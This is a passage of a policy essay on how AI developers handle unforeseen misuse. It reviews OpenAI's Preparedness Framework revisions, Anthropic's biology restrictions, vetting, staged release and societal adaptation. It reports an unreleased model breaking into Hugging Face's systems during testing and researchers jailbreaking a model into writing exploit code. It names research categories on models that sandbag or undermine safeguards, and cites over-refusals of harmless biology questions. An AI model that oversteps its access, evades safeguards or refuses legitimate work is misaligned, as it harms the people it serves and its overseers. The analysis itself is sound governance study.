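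OpenAI's Preparedness team, which also ran the public challenge described earlier, had to watch for new categories of risk and make the case for adding them. It drew on published research and the misuse OpenAI observed. The team had to report every month, unless its superiors changed the schedule, to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. To propose a new category, it had to supply draft wording and the evidence for and against. The advisory group would assess the case, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could overrule that decision.

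The team was looking for whole categories of catastrophe, so a new kind of fraud against beekeepers would not have qualified. Even a catastrophic risk had no score until the leadership added it to the list, and under the framework's rules a risk without a score could not delay a release. OpenAI also promised outside audits, but only of its scores and safeguards for the tracked categories. The team could have met the requirement by reporting every month that it had found nothing, however little it had searched.

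### The five criteria of 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, no longer has the element on unknown unknowns. OpenAI did not mention the removal in the twelve-item change log, or in the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. To become a tracked category, a risk must meet five criteria:

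- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, allowing for its scale, its cost and the kind of person responsible.
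- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

A risk that nobody has described can't pass the first two criteria. Identifying a causal path requires saying who would use the capability and for what, and writing a test requires knowing which answers from the model would be dangerous. The chemists' model mentioned at the start could already pick out toxic compounds, but nobody could have written down the path to a weapon or tested for it until somebody thought of that use.

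The two criteria are reasonable rules for adding a category, because a tracked category needs a threshold and nobody can set one for a danger they have never thought of. The 2023 version also required a description before a new risk could join the list, but version 2 changed who has to identify the candidates. In version 2, OpenAI says it relies on a "holistic risk assessment" of its own research and signals, with advice where appropriate from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. Version 2 does not assign a team to search for new categories or set a schedule for reporting on the search.

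OpenAI now reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and the whole framework at least once a year. If someone notices a new danger, a monthly report would follow about two weeks later on average, and an annual review about six months later. OpenAI can act sooner, and has a fast track for urgent risks. But if open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, as they did in early 2026, a dangerous ability could appear in a closed model and then in a downloadable one between two annual reviews.

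The fourth criterion suits cheap tools better than the others do because it considers what an outcome costs and what kind of person could achieve it. A weapon that used to need a team and now needs one person can therefore count as new. The fixed 2021 baseline also keeps OpenAI from missing a large total increase by comparing each model only with the previous one. Another clause weakens this protection by letting OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

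### What the research categories add

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also introduced research categories, for dangers that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria for its tracked categories. Four of the five concern the model's own behavior: acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and copying itself, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI says it can't fully study without classified information. OpenAI says it will develop threat models and better tests in each area, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

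The research categories partly make up for the second criterion, that a tracked risk be measurable. With the tracked categories alone, OpenAI might have no reason to work on a danger until somebody had found a way to measure it. Under the research categories, it names such a danger and reviews it periodically, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. These categories don't help with a danger that nobody has named. Most of them also concern a model that acts against its developer's wishes, so they would cover few of the new things people do with a model that follows their instructions.

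These categories also have weaker consequences. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, objects that OpenAI set no High or Critical thresholds for them, and proposes setting thresholds even for risks nobody can yet measure. Until those risks can be measured, OpenAI could rely on its staff's judgement and treat a suspected High capability as a real one. This seems workable for dangers that have already been identified, though staff under pressure to release a model may be slow to suspect anything.

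### Was the promise worth keeping?

Critics of OpenAI disagree about the removal. One of them welcomes it in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, because the element on unknown unknowns "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The post doesn't explain why the element never made sense, but one good reason is that no result could have shown that the team had failed. The post also gives no evidence that OpenAI ignored the element, though it accuses OpenAI of ignoring two other promises from 2023, one to let outsiders audit its scores and one to test versions of its models trained for particular misuses. If that is right, OpenAI may well have neglected the promise about unknown unknowns too. The Preparedness Challenge doesn't prove otherwise, because OpenAI launched it before making that promise.

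The critic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* thinks the removal was a mistake. OpenAI used to treat unknown unknowns as "a threat category without having to identify them first", the critic says, but now it will revise the framework only once they become known. The critic thinks OpenAI's approach to safeguards also assumes that people can list the risks and deal with them one by one. Version 2 supports this reading, because it requires OpenAI to address "all plausible known vectors", meaning the known routes to a severe harm, to show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough. Even a listed harm could therefore get past the safeguards if it came by an unknown route.

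This critic worries mainly about future models that are cleverer than the people testing them, and accepts that a list can work for models whose behavior people can anticipate. But a list can miss kinds of misuse long before models become that clever, because a swindler with an ordinary model may know his victims better than the company's staff do.

The 2023 version did less than its defender suggests, because it had a heading for unknown unknowns but set no threshold for them. Dropping the category removed no direct protection, but it did remove a named team, a monthly deadline and readers on the board who could have asked why the report was always empty. OpenAI could have kept these and added a test. For example, the team could have recorded each risk it considered in a dated log, then compared the log each year with the new kinds of misuse that investigators had found. If investigators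 had found ten and none was in the log, the search would clearly have been failing. The comparison would miss any misuse that nobody had detected, but it would have let OpenAI partly check whether it was keeping its promise.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the 2023 duty had still been in force, outsiders could at least have asked who was now responsible for it.

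### Other companies

OpenAI's approach resembles that of its competitors. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired the five criteria, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* adds that OpenAI now ties specific safeguards to each named risk, as Anthropic does, and that other developers' frameworks share several of the faults in OpenAI's.

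Google DeepMind (2025) says assessments under its Frontier Safety Framework include "systematic risk identification" as well as tests of known dangers. In April 2026 it added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. More levels may give earlier or finer warnings within a domain, but they don't help with domains missing from the framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including some form of internal and external oversight and an intention to update the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so. Periodic updates let a company add new risks once someone has found them, but they don't ensure that anyone looks for new risks.

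### What the law has added

In 2026 OpenAI also had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It covers four categories of what OpenAI calls systemic risk: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

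Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so it overlaps with the 2023 persuasion category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion in April 2025, even though recent models had reached the medium level. OpenAI said that the risk didn't fit its new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* countered that persuasion could be irremediable in practice, because people persuaded by a model might not want to undo the effect.

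OpenAI now leaves manipulation out of the framework based on its own criteria but includes it in the one it wrote to comply with the law. The legal requirements probably explain the difference. An outside list can therefore correct a company's own list, at least for dangers the outsiders already know about. The correction is only partial, because OpenAI has set no risk levels for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

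The governance framework does allow for other risks. OpenAI says the four categories are the ones it "currently" addresses, and it defines systemic risk more broadly, as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". It looks for such risks through internal research and advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments, including the European Commission. But the framework, like the EU's AI Act, does not specify who must be able to foresee a risk for it to count as "foreseeable".

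Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report in which it explains why the risks of its most capable models are acceptable. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed. But the attack frameworks described earlier gave people new ways to misuse models that hadn't changed. Under a separate rule for models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI must reassess the risks if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier justification no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident. A new misuse could therefore lead to a reassessment if OpenAI heard about it and thought it important enough.

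OpenAI also reviews the governance framework as a whole at least once every 12 months. Its legal department oversees the changes, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for following the European code. OpenAI must publish these changes within 30 days, with its reasons. If the same rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to explain why it dropped the search for unknown unknowns.

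### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting starts from an event, so it can cover misuse that nobody predicted. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from automatic monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how serious the incident is, investigate the cause and decide whether the law requires a report. If it does, OpenAI must inform the authorities by a set deadline. The California law has its own category of "critical safety incidents", and OpenAI's internal plan also covers incidents that the company doesn't have to report.

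Through these duties, a government could learn of a misuse that was on nobody's list, but only after it had begun. The company is also the first to judge whether an event meets the legal definition. And it can't report misuse that its monitoring doesn't detect, so a regulator might first hear about such misuse from victims or the police.

### Harms too small to count

The governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher, at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from most of the cheap tools described earlier would still fall below even the lower threshold. If 25,000 users of the fake dating apps had lost $100 each, for example, the total would have been $2.5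 million, or 0.25% of the $1 billion threshold.

About 30,000 frauds like the one against the beekeepers, who lost $33,000, would cost their victims $1 billion, but none would come near the limit if each counted as a separate incident. The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, so enough small frauds might together meet its severity test. However, it would take about six million of them to reach $200 billion. The losses would also build up gradually, and people could take measures against them, so OpenAI might well decide that the frauds failed the fifth criterion.

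OpenAI says its high bar lets it give the most severe risks the attention they deserve. A company that tried to track every possible harm would probably test for most of them badly, and a model's release is a poor time to deal with harms such as fraud against beekeepers. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover less severe harms. For persuasion, these are the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supports laws and technical standards for showing where content came from.

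Such measures may suit small harms better than release thresholds do. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to measure these harms before a release or to delay a model because of them. If cheap tools mainly lead to more varied misuse, much of the growth in misuse will be in these small harms, where OpenAI has made the fewest public commitments.

### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

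OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. One reason was that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected".

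OpenAI does not describe anyone as having intended the harm, so the breach was not misuse. But it shows that a company can have the right category on its list and still miss the danger. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023, but the harm came from a model it was still testing and whose ability it had misjudged. In the terms used earlier for threat models, this was a familiar harm that came by an unfamiliar route.

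The other reason was Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In version 2, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the model the Critical rating and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, and it had meanwhile strengthened its safeguards and paused some training. Even so, a company that plans to handle new risks by revising its framework has to finish the revision in time.

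Some of the safeguards that OpenAI added in August don't depend on a list of harms. For instance, a model that can't reach the internet can't attack an outside company online, even by a method nobody has thought of. But this isolation is a measure for research and testing, and it doesn't stop a paying customer from using a released model to write fraudulent letters.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says the company also wants structured safety documents before any further run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. Under a threshold system, work goes ahead unless a test finds a listed danger. A safety case puts more of the burden on the developer, who has to argue that the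 work is safe. A reviewer can then object that the argument leaves something out, but still has to notice the gap. OpenAI was still writing a framework for these practices in September, and its guidelines cover training rather than what customers do later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by the stage a model has reached (research, use inside the company or release to the public) instead of by type of harm. Protection against misuse comes under public release, and a separate part covers responding to incidents and disclosing them.

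Outsiders now have a larger part in checking this work. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in independent evaluators if it decides that a release warrants it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with rules on settling disputes and publishing results. OpenAI describes their task as evaluating the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Assessors with that kind of access could also compare the company's list of tracked risks with the misuse its investigators have found, but OpenAI doesn't mention this.

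## What protects people when a misuse was not foreseen?

Some protective measures work only if somebody has described the misuse beforehand. For example, a filter for letters demanding registration fees from beekeepers can't exist until somebody thinks of that fraud. Other measures need much less foresight. A bank that holds unusual payments for a day can stop the same fraud even if nobody at the bank has thought of it.

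| Measure | What somebody must know beforehand | What it can do about an unforeseen misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for a named harm | The harm, and what requests for it look like | Little, unless the new misuse resembles the old one |
| Limit on a whole field | Which field the danger will come from | Block it if it falls within that field |
| Vetted access | Which abilities are dangerous, and whom to trust | Keep strangers away from those abilities |
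| Staged release | That a new model may have dangerous abilities | Give people time to find them before everyone has the model |
| Fast response | Nothing, but somebody must notice the misuse | Stop it from continuing or spreading |
| Societal adaptation | Which people or systems need protection | Reduce the damage, often whatever the method |

Filters for named harms can work well within their scope. In one of the biological cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, the filters on its stronger models covered a researcher's work, so the researcher got help only from its weakest models. The company estimates that this help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given. But the filters hardly affected the toxin research described earlier, which was outside their scope.

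### Restricting a whole field

In 2025, Anthropic said its biological filters were meant to block only "the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. This seemed enough at the time because the company's tests showed that its models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it was "no longer certain" that this was enough. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives two reasons. The company had become concerned about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed sophisticated specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used to deliver gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.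 The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave beginners little measurable help, doesn't answer this concern because it included no trained scientists.

When Fable 5 launched, classifiers redirected most questions about biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier can identify a question about biology much more easily than it can judge whether the answer could contribute to a weapon, and it can do so even if nobody knows what the weapon would be. The restriction still depends on one prediction, that the danger will come from these fields. Fable 5 also had broad limits on cybersecurity, but none of these restrictions would stop a new kind of fraud.

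In August, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could make a malicious person significantly more capable, but in September it said only that it could no longer offer the assurance it had given for older models. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of a later model's chemical and biological assessment, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment. The danger could therefore be larger or smaller than the company believes.

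Acting on uncertain evidence can make sense if the possible harm is great enough. Suppose a restriction costs researchers $10 million a month and the attack it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The restriction is worth having if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one in 10,000 each month. It may lower the chance by less than its designers hope, because blocked users may turn to other models. No laboratory test can measure a probability as small as one in 10,000, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster could use this argument to justify restricting almost any field, and no test result would be good enough to lift the restriction.

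### What the biology limits cost researchers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew the limits would frustrate legitimate users. It chose them because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. At launch, the classifiers for all the restricted fields together intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions. However, the rate for biologists could have been much higher. If one session in fifty belonged to a biologist and the classifiers intervened in every one, those sessions would make up only 2 per cent of the total.

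In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut redirected biology requests by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Most of the questions the classifier had been redirecting were therefore ones Anthropic later considered safe to answer, such as how to interpret a patient's test results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of this work requires dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

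*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes how a molecular biologist asked several models in September 2026 to explain how a technique for preparing clinical samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and every open-weight model in the comparison answered. The biologist gave the best answers 85 per cent. This was one question marked by one person, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen. The same researcher reports that an earlier Claude model refused to explain the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. If so, the safeguard blocked a harmless question while allowing riskier ones.

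### Vetting users

A question about a dangerous virus may come from a vaccine developer or from someone who wants to spread it, and the wording may be identical. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a safety system can't decide well whether to answer without knowing who is asking and why, and proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. This helps with unforeseen misuse because the AI developer vets the user instead of listing everything the user might do.

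Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2 must apply through a verification programme for life scientists or one for security teams, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Anthropic exempted a few users from its biological filters in 2025, it said its staff vetted them by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

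Customers of these models must also normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Investigators who discover a new misuse can then search the past month for other examples. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes a temporary exception for some verified security customers whose existing agreements bar the company from keeping their data.

Wybitul proposes a framework but reports no trial, so his paper doesn't show how many malicious people vetting would stop. Vetting would probably stop a lone stranger more reliably than a dishonest employee of a respectable laboratory. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases had real jobs and institutions, so checking their employers' intentions would have mattered more than checking the scientists' identities. Someone with stolen credentials could also get around vetting, as the hacktivist's use of other people's API keys showed. Vetting also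 puts independent researchers and small laboratories at a disadvantage, because they may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

Vetting users suits rare abilities with few legitimate users. The beekeeper fraud requires only help with a letter, and a company can't sensibly vet everyone who wants that.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few users and widens access as it learns more. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in the model's safety assessment that it decided against general release because of the large increase in abilities. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards.

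Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses this period to study what its strongest model can do in an attack before attackers have access to it. Defenders can also use the model to repair their own software. Neither task requires predicting who will attack or why, and a repaired flaw is closed to every kind of attacker.

The small group that gets a model first can reveal only what its members try. Glasswing's partners are security specialists, so they may well discover new hacking abilities, but they have no reason to run fake dating apps. A staged release meant to reveal other misuse would need fraud investigators, people who help victims of stalking, and perhaps a few people from fields with no obvious connection to misuse.

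Governments are also becoming interested in staged release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Responding quickly

A developer that fails to foresee a misuse can still limit the damage by reacting quickly, and the most drastic reaction is to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

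Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The 99 per cent figure covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

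The suspension may have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so the technique probably added little risk. In this case, researchers discovered the technique and their report reached the government. A criminal would probably have kept the technique secret, and the 19 days would have started only when somebody noticed it being used.

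Withdrawing a hosted model is the only safeguard that stops every misuse of it, foreseen or not. It also stops every legitimate use, so companies want to reserve it for serious cases. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for ranking jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would then need, and how easily other people could find the jailbreak. This should speed up decisions about hacking, but it would not help with a misuse that needs no jailbreak, such as the fake dating apps.

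### When layers of safeguards fail together

Fable 5 has several kinds of safeguard, on the principle that any one may fail but few harmful requests will get past them all. This approach, called defence in depth, works better when the safeguards miss different requests.

The numbers in this example are illustrations. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, adds a classifier, and has investigators look for suspicious patterns. Each of these three layers misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

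0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of harmful requests fall in a blind spot that all three layers share, and that the layers fail independently on the other 95 per cent. The share that gets through is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1 per cent.

That is about fifty times as many. In general, if b is the share of requests in the blind spot and each of k layers misses a share m of the rest, the total is

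b + (1 − b)mᵏ.

The total can't fall below b, however many layers with the same blind spot the developer adds. A fourth would reduce it only from 5.10 to 5.01 per cent. A much cruder measure without that blind spot would reduce it far more. If a bank's payment checks stop half of all cases, including half of those in the blind spot, the total drops to about 2.5 per cent.

Unforeseen misuse tends to fall in such a blind spot because the same company builds all the layers, often from the same threat model. If nobody there has thought of a misuse, nobody will write training examples, classifier rules or investigators' searches for it. Safeguards that judge individual messages would all have had trouble with the dating apps because the deception was in the advertising. If 60 per cent of unforeseen misuse fell in the shared blind spot, three layers together would miss slightly more than 60 per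 cent of such misuse.

A developer that tests three layers of safeguards only on misuses it has thought of will measure a 10 per cent failure rate for each layer and conclude that 0.1 per cent of harmful requests get through all three. That estimate doesn't cover misuses the developer has not foreseen, so it gains most from measures that other people design and run using different information.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

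*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Filters, vetting and staged release act on the first two steps, while societal adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the last three.

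Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing messages to a company's staff and steal secret documents:

- **Avoidance** makes the misuse harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details private, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter people.
- **Defence** keeps the attempt from succeeding. The company can train its staff, warn them about suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
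- **Remedy** reduces the damage after a successful theft. For instance, the company can keep some false documents on its servers so that the thief can't tell which are real.

These measures also depend on foresight to different degrees. Training staff to recognise a certain kind of email helps only while criminals keep sending that kind. Requiring a colleague's approval also works against a bribed employee or a thief who has guessed a password. Remedies often depend on foresight least. A hospital with a good copy of its records can restore them after an extortion attempt, a fire or an attack that nobody had imagined.

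For the beekeepers, avoidance might mean keeping their association's membership list off the internet. The bank's one-day hold on unusual payments would be a defence, and refunding the victims would be a remedy. None of these measures would require anyone to know whether the swindler had used AI.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to larger dangers. If AI-made propaganda misled enough voters, a country could investigate openly and, in an extreme case, run the election again. They list spare capacity and plans for rapid repair as protections against attacks on power or water supplies. They offer these measures as examples and don't claim any particular one would be worth its cost.

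The best evidence that adaptation works comes from older technologies. Bernardi and colleagues point out that collisions between cars and pedestrians in the UK rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Britain had to change its laws and habits, though it didn't have to ban cars, and many people died in the meantime. Project Glasswing is a current attempt at adaptation to AI as well as a staged release, since its partners use the model to strengthen software that other people rely on. The company reports that the partners have secured critically important software, but this doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

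### Restrict early or build resilience?

Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting an AI capability is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to do it. The last condition is hard to meet for a misuse that nobody has described. In Anthropic's view, its biology limits met the first two conditions, but they were far from targeted at first.

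In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner objects to restrictions that are meant to last. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models of the day from those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track the enormous computing resources that the most advanced models need. But models with a fixed level of ability keep getting cheaper to build, so a government that wanted to contain that ability would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land became a suspect.

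She proposes that society use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, companies could build new cyberdefence tools with the best models, and governments could help the operators of power and water systems prepare. For biology, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in either field and means these only as a sketch.

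When nobody foresees a misuse, the buffer can run out before anyone begins to prepare. If open-weight models catch up after six months, but people take four months to notice what the new ability makes possible, they have two months left to prepare. If they never notice, they can't prepare for that misuse specifically. General measures avoid this problem. Several of Toner's suggestions, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better disease monitoring, don't require anyone to know which pathogen is coming.

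In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a policy of restriction is brittle because it depends on one barrier, and a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break it. Resilience spreads the defences across society. Their best evidence is programs that automatically find software flaws on a scale no person can match. These programs have been freely available for years, to attackers as well as defenders. They became standard tools of defence, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

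Supporters of early restriction have a strong reply, that restriction is easier to reverse than release. A developer that waits three months can still publish its model's weights, but it can never recall them once they are published. The history of software may also be a poor guide to biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and people who die in the meantime can't benefit from what society learns. Waiting is especially valuable when nobody knows what a model can be used for, because it gives people time to find out.

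Opponents of restriction argue that it also takes the tools away from defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient, and even its expansion by about 150 organisations reaches very few such bodies. A hospital can use an open-weight model on its own computers to check its systems for flaws without sending patient records to another company. Bernardi and colleagues add that open release lets outsiders examine a model and keeps power from concentrating in a few firms, though they note that people have used open-weight models to make sexual images of real people without consent. Restraint by one developer also achieves little if another publishes a similar model a few months later.

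The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Toner supports delaying open release by months or years if people use the time to prepare, but concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent catastrophic attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They don't expect a painless transition, and recall a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

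People still disagree about how long a delay should last and which abilities it should cover. The case for delay seems strongest where a single misuse could do irreparable damage and defences take years to build, as with some biological work. It is weak for writing persuasive letters, since open-weight models can already do that and banks can limit the losses. Hacking falls in between, because a large software company may fix a flaw within days while a small hospital may leave it open for years.

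Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a political disadvantage. It needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government has provided little of this so far. A restriction, by contrast, can be a single order to a few companies. The order of 12 June took two models away from every user the same day, but no comparable order could make every hospital in the country keep a working copy of its records.
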